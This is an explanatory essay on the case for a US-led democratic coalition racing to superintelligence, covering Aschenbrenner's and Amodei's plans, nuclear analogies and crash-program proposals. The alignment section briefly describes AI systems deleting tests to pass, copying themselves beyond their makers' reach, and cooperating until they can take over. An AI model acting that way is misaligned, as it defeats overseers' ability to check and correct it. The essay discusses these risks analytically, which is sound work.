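# The argument that a democratic coalition's lead in AI could secure a stable world order, and the replies to it

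## What the argument claims and the ideas it rests on

The coalition strategy is a plan for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its advocates want the United States and allied democracies to build such AI first, by a wide margin, and then use the power it brings to set terms for everyone else. If the plan works, they expect a stable world order that no rival can overturn.

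The plan matters because people fear very different dangers from advanced AI, and governments would normally need a separate remedy for each. A terrorist group might use AI to design a virus. A dictator could staff the police and the army with robots that never refuse an order. Two states in a close race might each skip the safety work and lose control of what they build. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, describes all these kinds of danger in *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series that did much to spread the argument. A coalition far enough ahead could in principle deal with all of them at once by imposing safety rules on every other developer. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called the most basic version of this idea a "pivotal act", in which someone uses a trustworthy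 AI to halt every competing project.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. One such system could draft a contract, repair a database and plan a chemistry experiment, whereas a chess program, however strong, only plays chess. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than AGI. It might take an afternoon to find a weapon design that would take the best human teams ten years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

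Writers often blur AGI and superintelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. The difference affects how much a lead matters. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case being first to develop it would matter less. They think the case for a decisive military advantage is clearest for superintelligence.

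An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Suppose an AI system takes over most of the work in an AI laboratory and compresses a year of progress into three months. The better system that results does the next year's worth in less than three months, and so on. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe how computing power and energy replace the skill of human researchers as the limit on progress. AI may then loosen even those limits by designing better chips. Rendall and colleagues think the current role of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this process. They also report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production.

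A lead is the time a rival would need to match the front-runner's present capability. If China needed six months to build what an American laboratory has today, the American lead would be six months. The size of the resulting gap in capability depends on how fast capability is rising. If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every six months, China has half of what the laboratory has. If an intelligence explosion cuts the doubling time to one month for six months, and China is still six months behind at the end, it has one sixty-fourth. (The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time.) This is roughly why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive, though the arithmetic doesn't establish that sixty-four times the capability would give anything close to sixty-four times the military power.

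Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. For example, an aligned coding system asked to make a faulty program pass its tests will repair the program, while a misaligned one may delete the tests. As long as the makers can notice this and switch the system off, they have an ordinary fault to fix. Loss of control occurs when a system pursues unintended aims and its makers can no longer stop it, for instance because it has copied itself onto computers they cannot reach. Amadori and colleagues describe theories of how this could happen, ranging from a single system that cooperates until it can take over to a slow handover in which AI replaces people in one economic and political role after another.

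### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is enough power to get one's way against all rivals and to keep that position indefinitely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" could be an AI project or the AI itself.

Bostrom asked whether a single project would get to dictate the future. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, he split this into two questions. The first was whether a project would gain a large enough advantage to do so, and the second was whether it would use that advantage to form what he called a singleton. A singleton is a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. The hope that one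 early success could block many catastrophes depends on something like a singleton, even where its advocates avoid the word.

Bostrom argues that the outcome depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one. In the historical technology races he looked at, that gap ranged from a few months to a few years. A fast takeoff, meaning a quick climb from human-level AI to superintelligence, could turn a gap of that size into a huge difference in capability. The leader would also benefit if ideas spread slowly, or if a project that was far enough ahead could easily stay there. Pimpale expects today's language models to take months or years to reach strong superintelligence, rather than the hours or weeks earlier theorists imagined, and concludes that several projects might advance together with none far ahead.

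In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the idea in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. He argued that small groups with a new technology usually sell it or fall behind, because the rest of the world does more research than they can. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This objection is much weaker against a coalition of states, which starts with a large share of the world's output, soldiers and chip factories. But the coalition's rivals are also states, some with nuclear weapons, which Christiano's estimate leaves out. A broader version of the objection is that progress will be gradual, that trade and theft will spread it across many projects, and that weaker powers will band together against the leader. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*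 describes this view in order to dispute it.

Historical examples of a decisive strategic advantage are harder to find than one might expect. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a nation that alone possessed superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Members of Grace's reading group had already debated that case, and some objected that the Spaniards also owed their victory to disease and many local allies. Such an advantage also depends on the period. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough now.

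The early American nuclear monopoly is perhaps the closest parallel. For some years after 1945, only the United States had atomic weapons and a practical means of delivering them. According to Pimpale, several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of dead. The United States did not use its very large advantage to stop its rival, and lost it when the Soviet Union built its own weapons and bombers. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define a decisive advantage as one that lets its holder prevail in every sphere of power indefinitely. The American advantage did not meet this definition, and they say it is far from clear whether AI could provide one that does.

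Pimpale makes political will part of the definition of a decisive advantage. An engineered plague, for example, gives no such advantage to a democracy that would never release it, even if a terrorist group would. This seems right for the coalition strategy, which needs a capability that elected governments would be willing to use, or at least credibly threaten to use. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton.

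### From Hammond's proposal to the deterrence reply

The policy debate developed in less than two years. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* that October. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent its report to Congress on 19 November 2024. Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Wang, then head of Scale AI, published the deterrence reply in March 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*.

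Hammond's proposal shares its wartime model with some later proposals, but its purpose was different. He made it in *Politico* and expanded it a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and do alignment research together. The government would build highly secure data centres with no connection to outside networks, train models for its own use and let academics study the internal workings of large models.

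He sorted research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Work that extended existing models could go ahead freely. A company that wanted to build a model incrementally more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose its plans, accept outside audits and keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) closed-source. The largest training runs could take place only in the government's data centres.

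Hammond wanted the government to build models far stronger than companies could yet afford, including dangerous ones, to learn what they could do years before they reached the market. He did not want to slow AI down. The original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money and GPT-4 at most about $200 million to train, so he thought several billion dollars could achieve a lot. He admitted that such a project might accidentally leap to superintelligence, and preferred to run that risk in a sealed facility. One of the project's purposes was to prevent an arms race between American companies. He did not list beating China as a purpose, whereas the later advocates of a race had a rival state in mind. He treated the domestic project as a first step towards an international framework.

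### The argument in six claims

Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* divides the case for racing into four theses: that AI could in theory give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is its best option even if rivals react badly. These theses concern whether to race. The claim that a stable world order would follow requires further premises.

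1. Superintelligence gives a decisive strategic advantage. How intelligent the AI would have to be, and whether cyberattacks alone would suffice, are among the open research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).
2. The coalition gets there first, with a wide lead. A narrow win would leave it no time to spare.
3. It spends part of the lead on safety and keeps control of the AI. If it fails here, whatever advantage exists belongs to the AI.
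4. Rivals do not stop it by force, whether through sabotage or open attack, while they still can.
5. Rivals accept the terms it offers. Otherwise the coalition must coerce them indefinitely or disarm them.
6. It uses its power with restraint and stays answerable to its citizens.

Aschenbrenner asserts or hopes that the first five claims are true in the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on why the free world must prevail. He is less sure of the sixth. He writes of a "terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition, and hopes that the American constitutional tradition will hold. Katzke and Futerman treat war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home as three successive barriers to winning, which correspond to claims 4, 3 and 6.

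Since all six claims must hold, the plan's chance of success is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each claim has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the plan has about a 53 percent chance. At 80 percent each, it has about a 26 percent chance. These figures are illustrative, not anyone's estimates, but they show how moderate doubts about each claim can amount to serious doubt about the whole plan.

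The claims also affect one another. Katzke and Futerman build their critique on the point that the more clearly superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, the more reason a nuclear-armed rival has to attack before the project is finished. Good evidence for claim 1 therefore counts against claim 4. But one claim can also support another. Aschenbrenner expects rivals to negotiate once they see that they cannot win. If he is right, a wide lead under claim 2 makes claim 5 easier to achieve.

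A low overall chance of success would not by itself defeat the case for racing. Amadori and colleagues observe that advocates tend to say the coalition must try to win, without confidently predicting that it will. A person convinced that an authoritarian state will otherwise get there first might think a one-in-four chance worth taking. But that judgment depends on what the alternatives offer and how bad each kind of failure would be. If claim 5 proved false, the coalition might face a long and hostile standoff, which is bad but survivable. If claim 3 proved false, it could lose control of the most powerful technology in the world, and its own citizens would be no safer than anyone else.

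## How the coalition strategy is meant to work

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest step-by-step account of the strategy, in two chapters of *Situational Awareness*. "The Free World Must Prevail" argues that the democracies have to win, and "The Project" describes the government effort he expects to achieve this. Amodei's version takes up only a few paragraphs of a long essay on the good that AI could do, but it gave the strategy its best-known name.

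### Aschenbrenner's plan

The strategy begins with democracies pooling their resources. Aschenbrenner expects the leading American laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led project, and he wants close allies to join it. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other democracies would add a broader industrial base. The project would gather the best scientists and use every AI chip it could find. It would build its data centres in the United States, since Aschenbrenner does not want them in dictatorships that offer easy money.

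None of this helps if a rival can steal the results. Aschenbrenner thinks the Americans' main advantage is their algorithms, which within a few years could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But someone could explain the essential recipe in a one-hour call. Theft of an automated AI researcher's weights would do even more damage, because the rival could start its own intelligence explosion without training anything, and might run it faster by taking fewer precautions. He therefore wants the core researchers to work in a sealed government facility, under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. He doubts that any private company could hold off Chinese intelligence without help from American intelligence agencies.

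If the secrets don't leak, Aschenbrenner thinks the United States can reach superintelligence with a comfortable lead of about two years. Writing in 2024, he expected the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028, the intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. A rival two years behind at that point might be roughly where the democratic coalition was before the explosion began. He compares the military gap to the one between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War.

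He wants the coalition to use part of this lead for safety. It might pause for six months in the middle of the explosion to get more assurance that its systems are safe, or shift much of its computing power from making AI more capable to aligning it. A six-month pause would reduce a 24-month lead to 18 months, but would put a coalition with only a two-month lead four months behind.

Aschenbrenner gives an example of how hard such decisions could be. The alignment measurements look ambiguous, and a three-month delay would give the project more confidence. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead with them. He offers no rule for this case and isn't confident that a government would handle it well. But he thinks competing companies would handle it worse, partly because all the Western laboratories would have to slow down together and some would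 be tempted not to.

Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, the coalition offers its rivals a deal. It promises not to interfere in their affairs or to use superintelligence offensively against them, and it shares the peaceful benefits. In return, they give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy and accept restrictions on applications with military uses. Aschenbrenner expects them to negotiate because they will know they cannot win, though they would also have to believe the coalition's promise.

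The timing of this offer is a little unclear. Aschenbrenner also describes offering the bargain to a broad group of countries, including non-democracies, and hopes this would reduce the incentive to race. It could do that only if those countries received the offer well before anyone had won. The plan therefore seems to need an early offer to countries that have not yet committed to a race, and a later one to China.

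Finally, the coalition has to enforce the bargain. Aschenbrenner names Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups as actors it would have to stop from using their own superintelligence to develop weapons. The coalition would also need ways to shut down rogue systems from other people's careless projects. It would use its own AI to harden critical infrastructure against hacking and to help defences against biological weapons keep up with new methods of attack.

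Aschenbrenner wants such wide enforcement because technology has steadily made destruction easier, and he expects superintelligence to make it much easier still. The US government believes that North Korea has a dedicated biological weapons programme but only a "limited ability" to genetically engineer biological products. He asks what happens when millions of AI scientists remove that limit. Enforcement would have to continue indefinitely, because the knowledge of how to build superintelligence would not go away. The coalition therefore needs a lasting advantage, even though it gives up part of its lead under the plan.

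### The nuclear models

Aschenbrenner models the inner alliance on the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They also promised never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Aschenbrenner favors both the pooling and the consent rule. He argues that an alliance for superintelligence would have more talent and control the whole supply chain, and that its members could check how any one of them used the result.

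The 1943 pact worked well enough for building the bomb during the war, but it failed within five years as a check on the stronger partner. Congress, most of whose members knew nothing of the pact, cut off nearly all sharing of nuclear secrets with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1952. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid some of the wartime secrecy. He points out that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI project.

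Aschenbrenner models the wider offer on the nuclear arrangements of the following decades. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers help other countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses and inspects for military ones. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they keep access to civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner says that American military power ultimately backed this arrangement, and calls it the only path anyone has shown to work.

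It worked fairly well in that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people once feared. But the comparison needs care, partly because civilian help can spread military capability. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The line between civilian and military use is probably harder to draw for AI, since a system that can design a medicine may also be able to design a poison.

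The second, and I think more serious, is that the treaty did not ask America's main rival to disarm.

The Soviet Union helped write the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, kept its whole arsenal and had its own reasons to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China would give up what the coalition was keeping for itself, so its position would be closer to that of a non-nuclear state under the treaty than to that of the Soviet Union.

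### Why Aschenbrenner thinks only a lead will do

Aschenbrenner most fears a permanent dictatorship. A ruler with superintelligence could command robot soldiers and police, and could have loyal AI systems assess every citizen for signs of dissent, helped by nearly perfect lie detection. No coup or uprising could then succeed. If so, losing the race to such a ruler would be worse than losing an ordinary war, because later generations could not undo the result.

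He says he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and wants a system that lets people experiment and correct their mistakes. His argument does not depend on Americans having better values. He also admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and that it might behave responsibly abroad. But he cites its mass surveillance, its detention of Uyghurs and its suppression of freedom in Hong Kong as reasons not to rely on that.

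Aschenbrenner thinks one alternative to the coalition strategy, a treaty in which the United States and China agree not to rush to superintelligence, would break down because either party could suddenly sprint ahead before the other could respond. Arms controllers call this breakout. He compares such a treaty with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of weapons. An extra 100 secret warheads would hardly change the balance if each side had 5,000, but could decide a war if both had agreed to have none. He thinks AI resembles the second case, because a few months' head start in an intelligence explosion might give a decisive advantage. Each side would therefore be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other was already cheating.

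This argument assumes that a lead of months would be decisive and that a cheater could gain those months before anyone noticed. Aschenbrenner's own figures give some reason to doubt the second assumption. He expects the largest computing cluster to need about 100 gigawatts of power, and a cluster that size would be very hard to build in secret. However, a state might not need to build anything, because it could switch existing data centres from serving ordinary customers to AI research. Inspectors would then have to know what the computers were doing, which is much harder than knowing where they are.

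He limits the claim to the early period around superintelligence. The order he hopes for afterwards also requires states to give up superintelligence projects, but by then one party would be strong enough to punish any state that broke this commitment. In a close race, breaking it might determine which party became the strongest.

A close race would also leave no room for caution. He writes that with a lead of two months, the United States would almost certainly rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. New weapons would keep upsetting the military balance, and nobody would have time to think. Even a narrow American win would probably be a pyrrhic victory.

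Aschenbrenner also saw that his plan would give rivals "tremendous" incentives to strike first, at least at the start. He explains in the chapter's last footnote that rivals will have a limited time before the leading side's advantage becomes permanent. They would therefore have a strong reason to disable its computing clusters before it can use its AI to build physical systems such as impenetrable missile defence or swarms of drones. He also thinks there is a real chance that the race will end during a world war, since some analysts expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, about when he expected AGI.

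His answers are to guard the data centres against sabotage and attack, and to offer the deal before rivals become desperate. But he would make the offer when it becomes clear that the United States will win, which is also when rivals have the least time left to strike. The deal would prevent an attack only if rivals recognised that they had lost and still preferred American promises to a last attempt to stop the project.

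### Amodei's entente strategy

Amodei reaches a similar plan from a different starting point in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks AI will tend to improve health and reduce poverty, but sees no strong reason to expect it to favour peace or democracy. AI can help either side in a conflict. It also seems likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, which would especially help autocrats. People who want AI to favour democracy will therefore have to fight for that outcome.

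He also finds the term "AGI" imprecise and prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that could run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought such AI would probably help build even better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because factors other than intelligence would come to limit progress. His plan therefore relied less on an intelligence explosion than Aschenbrenner's did.

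In what Amodei calls an "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies seeks a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition then uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offers a share in the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) to more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace.

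As countries accept, the remaining adversaries become more isolated. Amodei hopes that even the worst of them will eventually be better off taking the same bargain, in which they stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. This might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Shortly before then, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had suggested that liberal democracy might be the final form of government. Amodei knows that this did not come true the first time, and says that achieving it with AI would be very difficult and would require extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick.

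He then describes how democracy might spread within other countries. Democratic governments could use their better AI to counter propaganda, and to provide information and AI services that autocracies could not technically block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia, to advise them on resisting a dictator. An autocrat considering the coalition's offer of medicines and growth would presumably take into account that those making it also hope his government will not last.

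### RAND and the word "entente"

An entente is an understanding between states that can stop short of a formal alliance, like the one that linked Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. In a footnote, Amodei credits the term to a forthcoming paper of that title from RAND, an American policy research organisation, which he says lays out roughly the strategy he describes. Soon afterwards the physicist Max Tegmark attributed the term to both Amodei and RAND in *The Hopium Wars*, an attack on the strategy, and reported that other people privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". RAND had apparently not published a paper under that title by late 2026, so Amodei's paragraphs remain the main public statement of the idea, and it is hard to know how far RAND's analysts agreed with them.

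Some people at RAND held related views. Its president, Jason Matheny, worked with Eric Schmidt and others on a December 2024 Hoover Institution publication that called on allied countries to secure a democratic advantage in the most advanced AI. It is unclear whether that publication drew on the promised paper.

RAND's later publications take several different approaches, so it would be a mistake to treat the entente strategy as RAND's settled position. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, set out six archetypal strategies and look for steps that would make sense under any of them. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* rejects a sprint to AGI and recommends a "diffusion marathon", in which the United States concentrates on getting AI into wide use. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy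 for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, say explicitly that their strategy is not for winning the race, and they want the United States to put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes.

### How the versions differ

Aschenbrenner puts the United States in charge. Allies contribute resources and have some oversight, but the rest of the world comes under what he calls a US-led umbrella, and a government project controls the most powerful AI. Amodei gives the leading role to a coalition of democracies. He asks for close cooperation between governments and private AI companies, and his sketch does not require the laboratories to merge. He leaves open who would decide if the members disagreed, for example about whether to threaten force. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would decide, though allies might object.

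Both plans rely on military power, but Aschenbrenner is much more explicit about how much they need. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, probably including the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them. Amodei's "robust military superiority" could mean anything from a strong deterrent to the same kind of dominance. His coalition needs enough power to make fighting it a bad choice, which might be less than Aschenbrenner expects.

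Aschenbrenner and Amodei also differ on how to bring rivals in. Aschenbrenner's coalition wins first and then makes China an offer, while Amodei's grows country by country until the holdouts are isolated. The gradual approach avoids a single moment of defeat and lets countries see whether the coalition keeps its promises. But it is slower, which gives a state that sees itself becoming isolated time to react.

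The world orders that Aschenbrenner and Amodei envision differ most in how they treat autocracies. Aschenbrenner would guarantee noninterference, so a Chinese government that accepted his terms could in principle go on ruling as before, except that it could not build superintelligence. This conflicts with his fear of permanent dictatorship, since the deal might protect one. Amodei hopes the whole world will become more democratic. That goal is more consistent with the fear of AI-enabled tyranny, but it gives autocrats less reason to agree.

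Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, offered a milder version in a July 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?". He too presented a choice between a future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. He called for better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions to set norms, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the body that coordinates internet addresses. His coalition would mostly build, trade and set standards, and at no stage would it defeat its rivals and dictate terms. His plan therefore requires much less than Aschenbrenner's, but also offers less protection if a rival refuses to cooperate.

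Amodei and Altman both run companies that stand to gain from faster AI development and from limits on Chinese competitors. Tegmark asks whether a wish to avoid regulation lies behind the case for scaling quickly, then sets the question aside. These interests are relevant, but they do not determine whether the argument is sound. Aschenbrenner had already left OpenAI when he made his argument.

### Amodei's restatement in 2026

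Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged the new essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. That is a fair description of its general direction. Amodei still wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead and to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and data centres, and he now calls denying them perhaps the most important single action available. But he changed his reasoning in several places, and some of the changes matter for the argument.

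He now explains what the lead is for in terms close to Aschenbrenner's. If a shortage of chips slows the autocracies for a few years, the democracies gain a buffer that lets them build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. Laws and industry standards would manage the race among the democracies' own companies. He admits that taking time over safety is in tension with staying ahead. His way of easing that tension is to slow the rival down, so that the leader does not have to speed up as much.

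He also takes the possibility of a runaway lead more seriously than he did in 2024, when he expected AI's contribution to its own improvement to have a modest effect. By 2026 AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic, and he thought one generation of AI might be building the next on its own within a year or two. The leader might then extend its lead until nobody could catch up. This brings his position closer to Aschenbrenner's and makes it matter more who is ahead when the process begins.

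Aschenbrenner worries mainly that states would break a treaty, while Amodei doubts that authoritarian states would agree to stop in the first place, because the technology is so valuable and no one could do much to enforce a ban. He thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because even dictators do not want terrorists to release a plague.

Amodei's essay is harder on autocracy than its predecessor. He writes of a coalition that could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, and of helping democratic intelligence services weaken them from the inside. He argues that a balance of power would not be enough, because several AI-equipped autocracies could each repress their own people indefinitely even if none could conquer the others. He also raises an even stronger position, that people cannot accept autocracy at all as a form of government once powerful AI exists. The Chinese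 government would find it difficult to see what it could safely agree to in this essay, whereas it could at least consider Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference.

Four months later, his company, Anthropic, published *2028* (2026), which adds figures and policies to the strategy and describes two possible futures. In the better one, the United States and its allies have stopped chip smuggling and ended Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres. They have also curbed distillation attacks, in which a company uses fake accounts to collect a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them. As a result, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028. The democracies use this lead to set rules for AI and to gain leverage in talks with Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the worse future, China is only a few months behind, and companies and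 governments on both sides feel more pressure to skip precautions.

The upper end of that range is the two years Aschenbrenner wanted, but Anthropic expects the contest for advantage to continue even with that lead. It warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. In the meantime, it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, though it expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. Aschenbrenner would make his offer once everyone can see that the United States has won. If Anthropic is right, that moment may never arrive, and the coalition would have to keep renewing its lead while bargaining with a rival that still had some hope of catching up.

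## The call for a government crash program

A crash program is a government-backed effort to build AGI or superintelligence as fast as possible. Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for one in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he compares leaving superintelligence to AI companies with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He gives several reasons for putting the state in charge, and they don't all support the same kind of program.

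### Aschenbrenner's reasons

He says security alone would make a government project necessary, because a company cannot vet its staff the way an intelligence agency can or defend a data centre against armed attack. He also thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories may finally move Congress to act. But the government could supply much of this protection without merging the laboratories. American defence companies build secret aircraft under government security rules and remain separate, competing businesses. State control also doesn't guarantee secrecy. The Manhattan Project had military guards and censored mail, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

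Aschenbrenner also worries that once AI has replaced most of a laboratory's staff, its chief executive might not need anyone's cooperation to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments, whereas the structures that AI companies invented to restrain themselves failed their first test. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. He adds that nobody gives private companies nuclear arsenals to keep the state's in check.

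The nuclear chain of command is a less comforting model than he suggests. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) points out that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Polls show that most Americans are uneasy about this, and some members of Congress have proposed limits. A superintelligence project with the same chain of command would move the decision from one chief executive to one president. The president at least answers to voters, but it would still be unclear how anyone could restrain the president.

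Aschenbrenner's safety argument depends on how fast AI develops. He thinks ordinary regulation may be adequate if AI develops slowly, but he likens getting through an intelligence explosion to fighting a war. A single commander could halt every American laboratory at once, whereas competing companies might not all agree to stop. This is an advantage if the commander wants to stop, but a project created to beat China would give its commander a strong reason to keep going.

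His plan requires enforcement abroad, which does need a state. No company can sign a treaty, guarantee another country's security or legitimately disable a rogue government's data centre. This is probably his strongest reason, but it doesn't settle who should train the models. Washington could buy the AI it needed for enforcement, much as it buys fighter jets.

Aschenbrenner would leave the companies a large role. He doesn't expect literal nationalisation, and suggests a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the big cloud providers, or contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. After the most dangerous period, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. He concedes that companies would be more involved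 than is usual for a weapon of mass destruction, since they may make parts of a nuclear weapon but may never possess a finished one.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", meaning he is predicting the government project more than recommending it. He compares the shift he expects to March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from playing down covid to shutting down the country and voting trillions in aid. Work on the atomic bomb also started slowly. The government at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for research, ignored a British report on the bomb for months, and began a full-scale effort only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

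The chapter advocates the project as well as predicting it. Aschenbrenner calls the project the only sane option and argues that, since it will happen anyway, it should start early enough to be organised properly. His prediction might also help bring the project about if officials or foreign governments believe it and act on it.

### The commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed something similar. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the national security effects of trade with China. It holds hearings and gives advice, but it cannot fund a program or order an agency to start one. Congress or the executive branch would have to act on its recommendations.

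All twelve commissioners voted for the 2024 report. They singled out ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important, and the first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The proposed crash program includes two specific measures. First, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. This would help because federal agencies usually depend on annual budgets, and a company is unlikely to build a huge data centre on the promise of one year's funding. Second, the secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. A factory making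 transformers would then have to fill orders for a DX-rated data centre before commercial orders and most military ones.

The recommendation is a few sentences long and covers only one part of the coalition strategy, which is to reach AGI first. It has no budget or deadline, and Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission offered no specific investment strategies. It also includes nothing about keeping control of AGI or about what China might do when it learned of the program. The commissioners gave allies no role, although they wanted a US-led coalition on trade and investment.

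Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who brought the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the method to the executive branch. When the interviewer raised the danger of losing control, he acknowledged that there would be risks to confront, but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". That preference concerns who should have AGI and doesn't address whether its owner could control it.

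Like the commission, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* urged the incoming administration to organise "moonshot" programs on the model of the Manhattan Project. Eric Schmidt, who chairs the organisation, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against such a project, so a prominent supporter turned against the idea quite early.

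### The evidence for a Chinese race

On the day the report appeared, Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence of this and found none. The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

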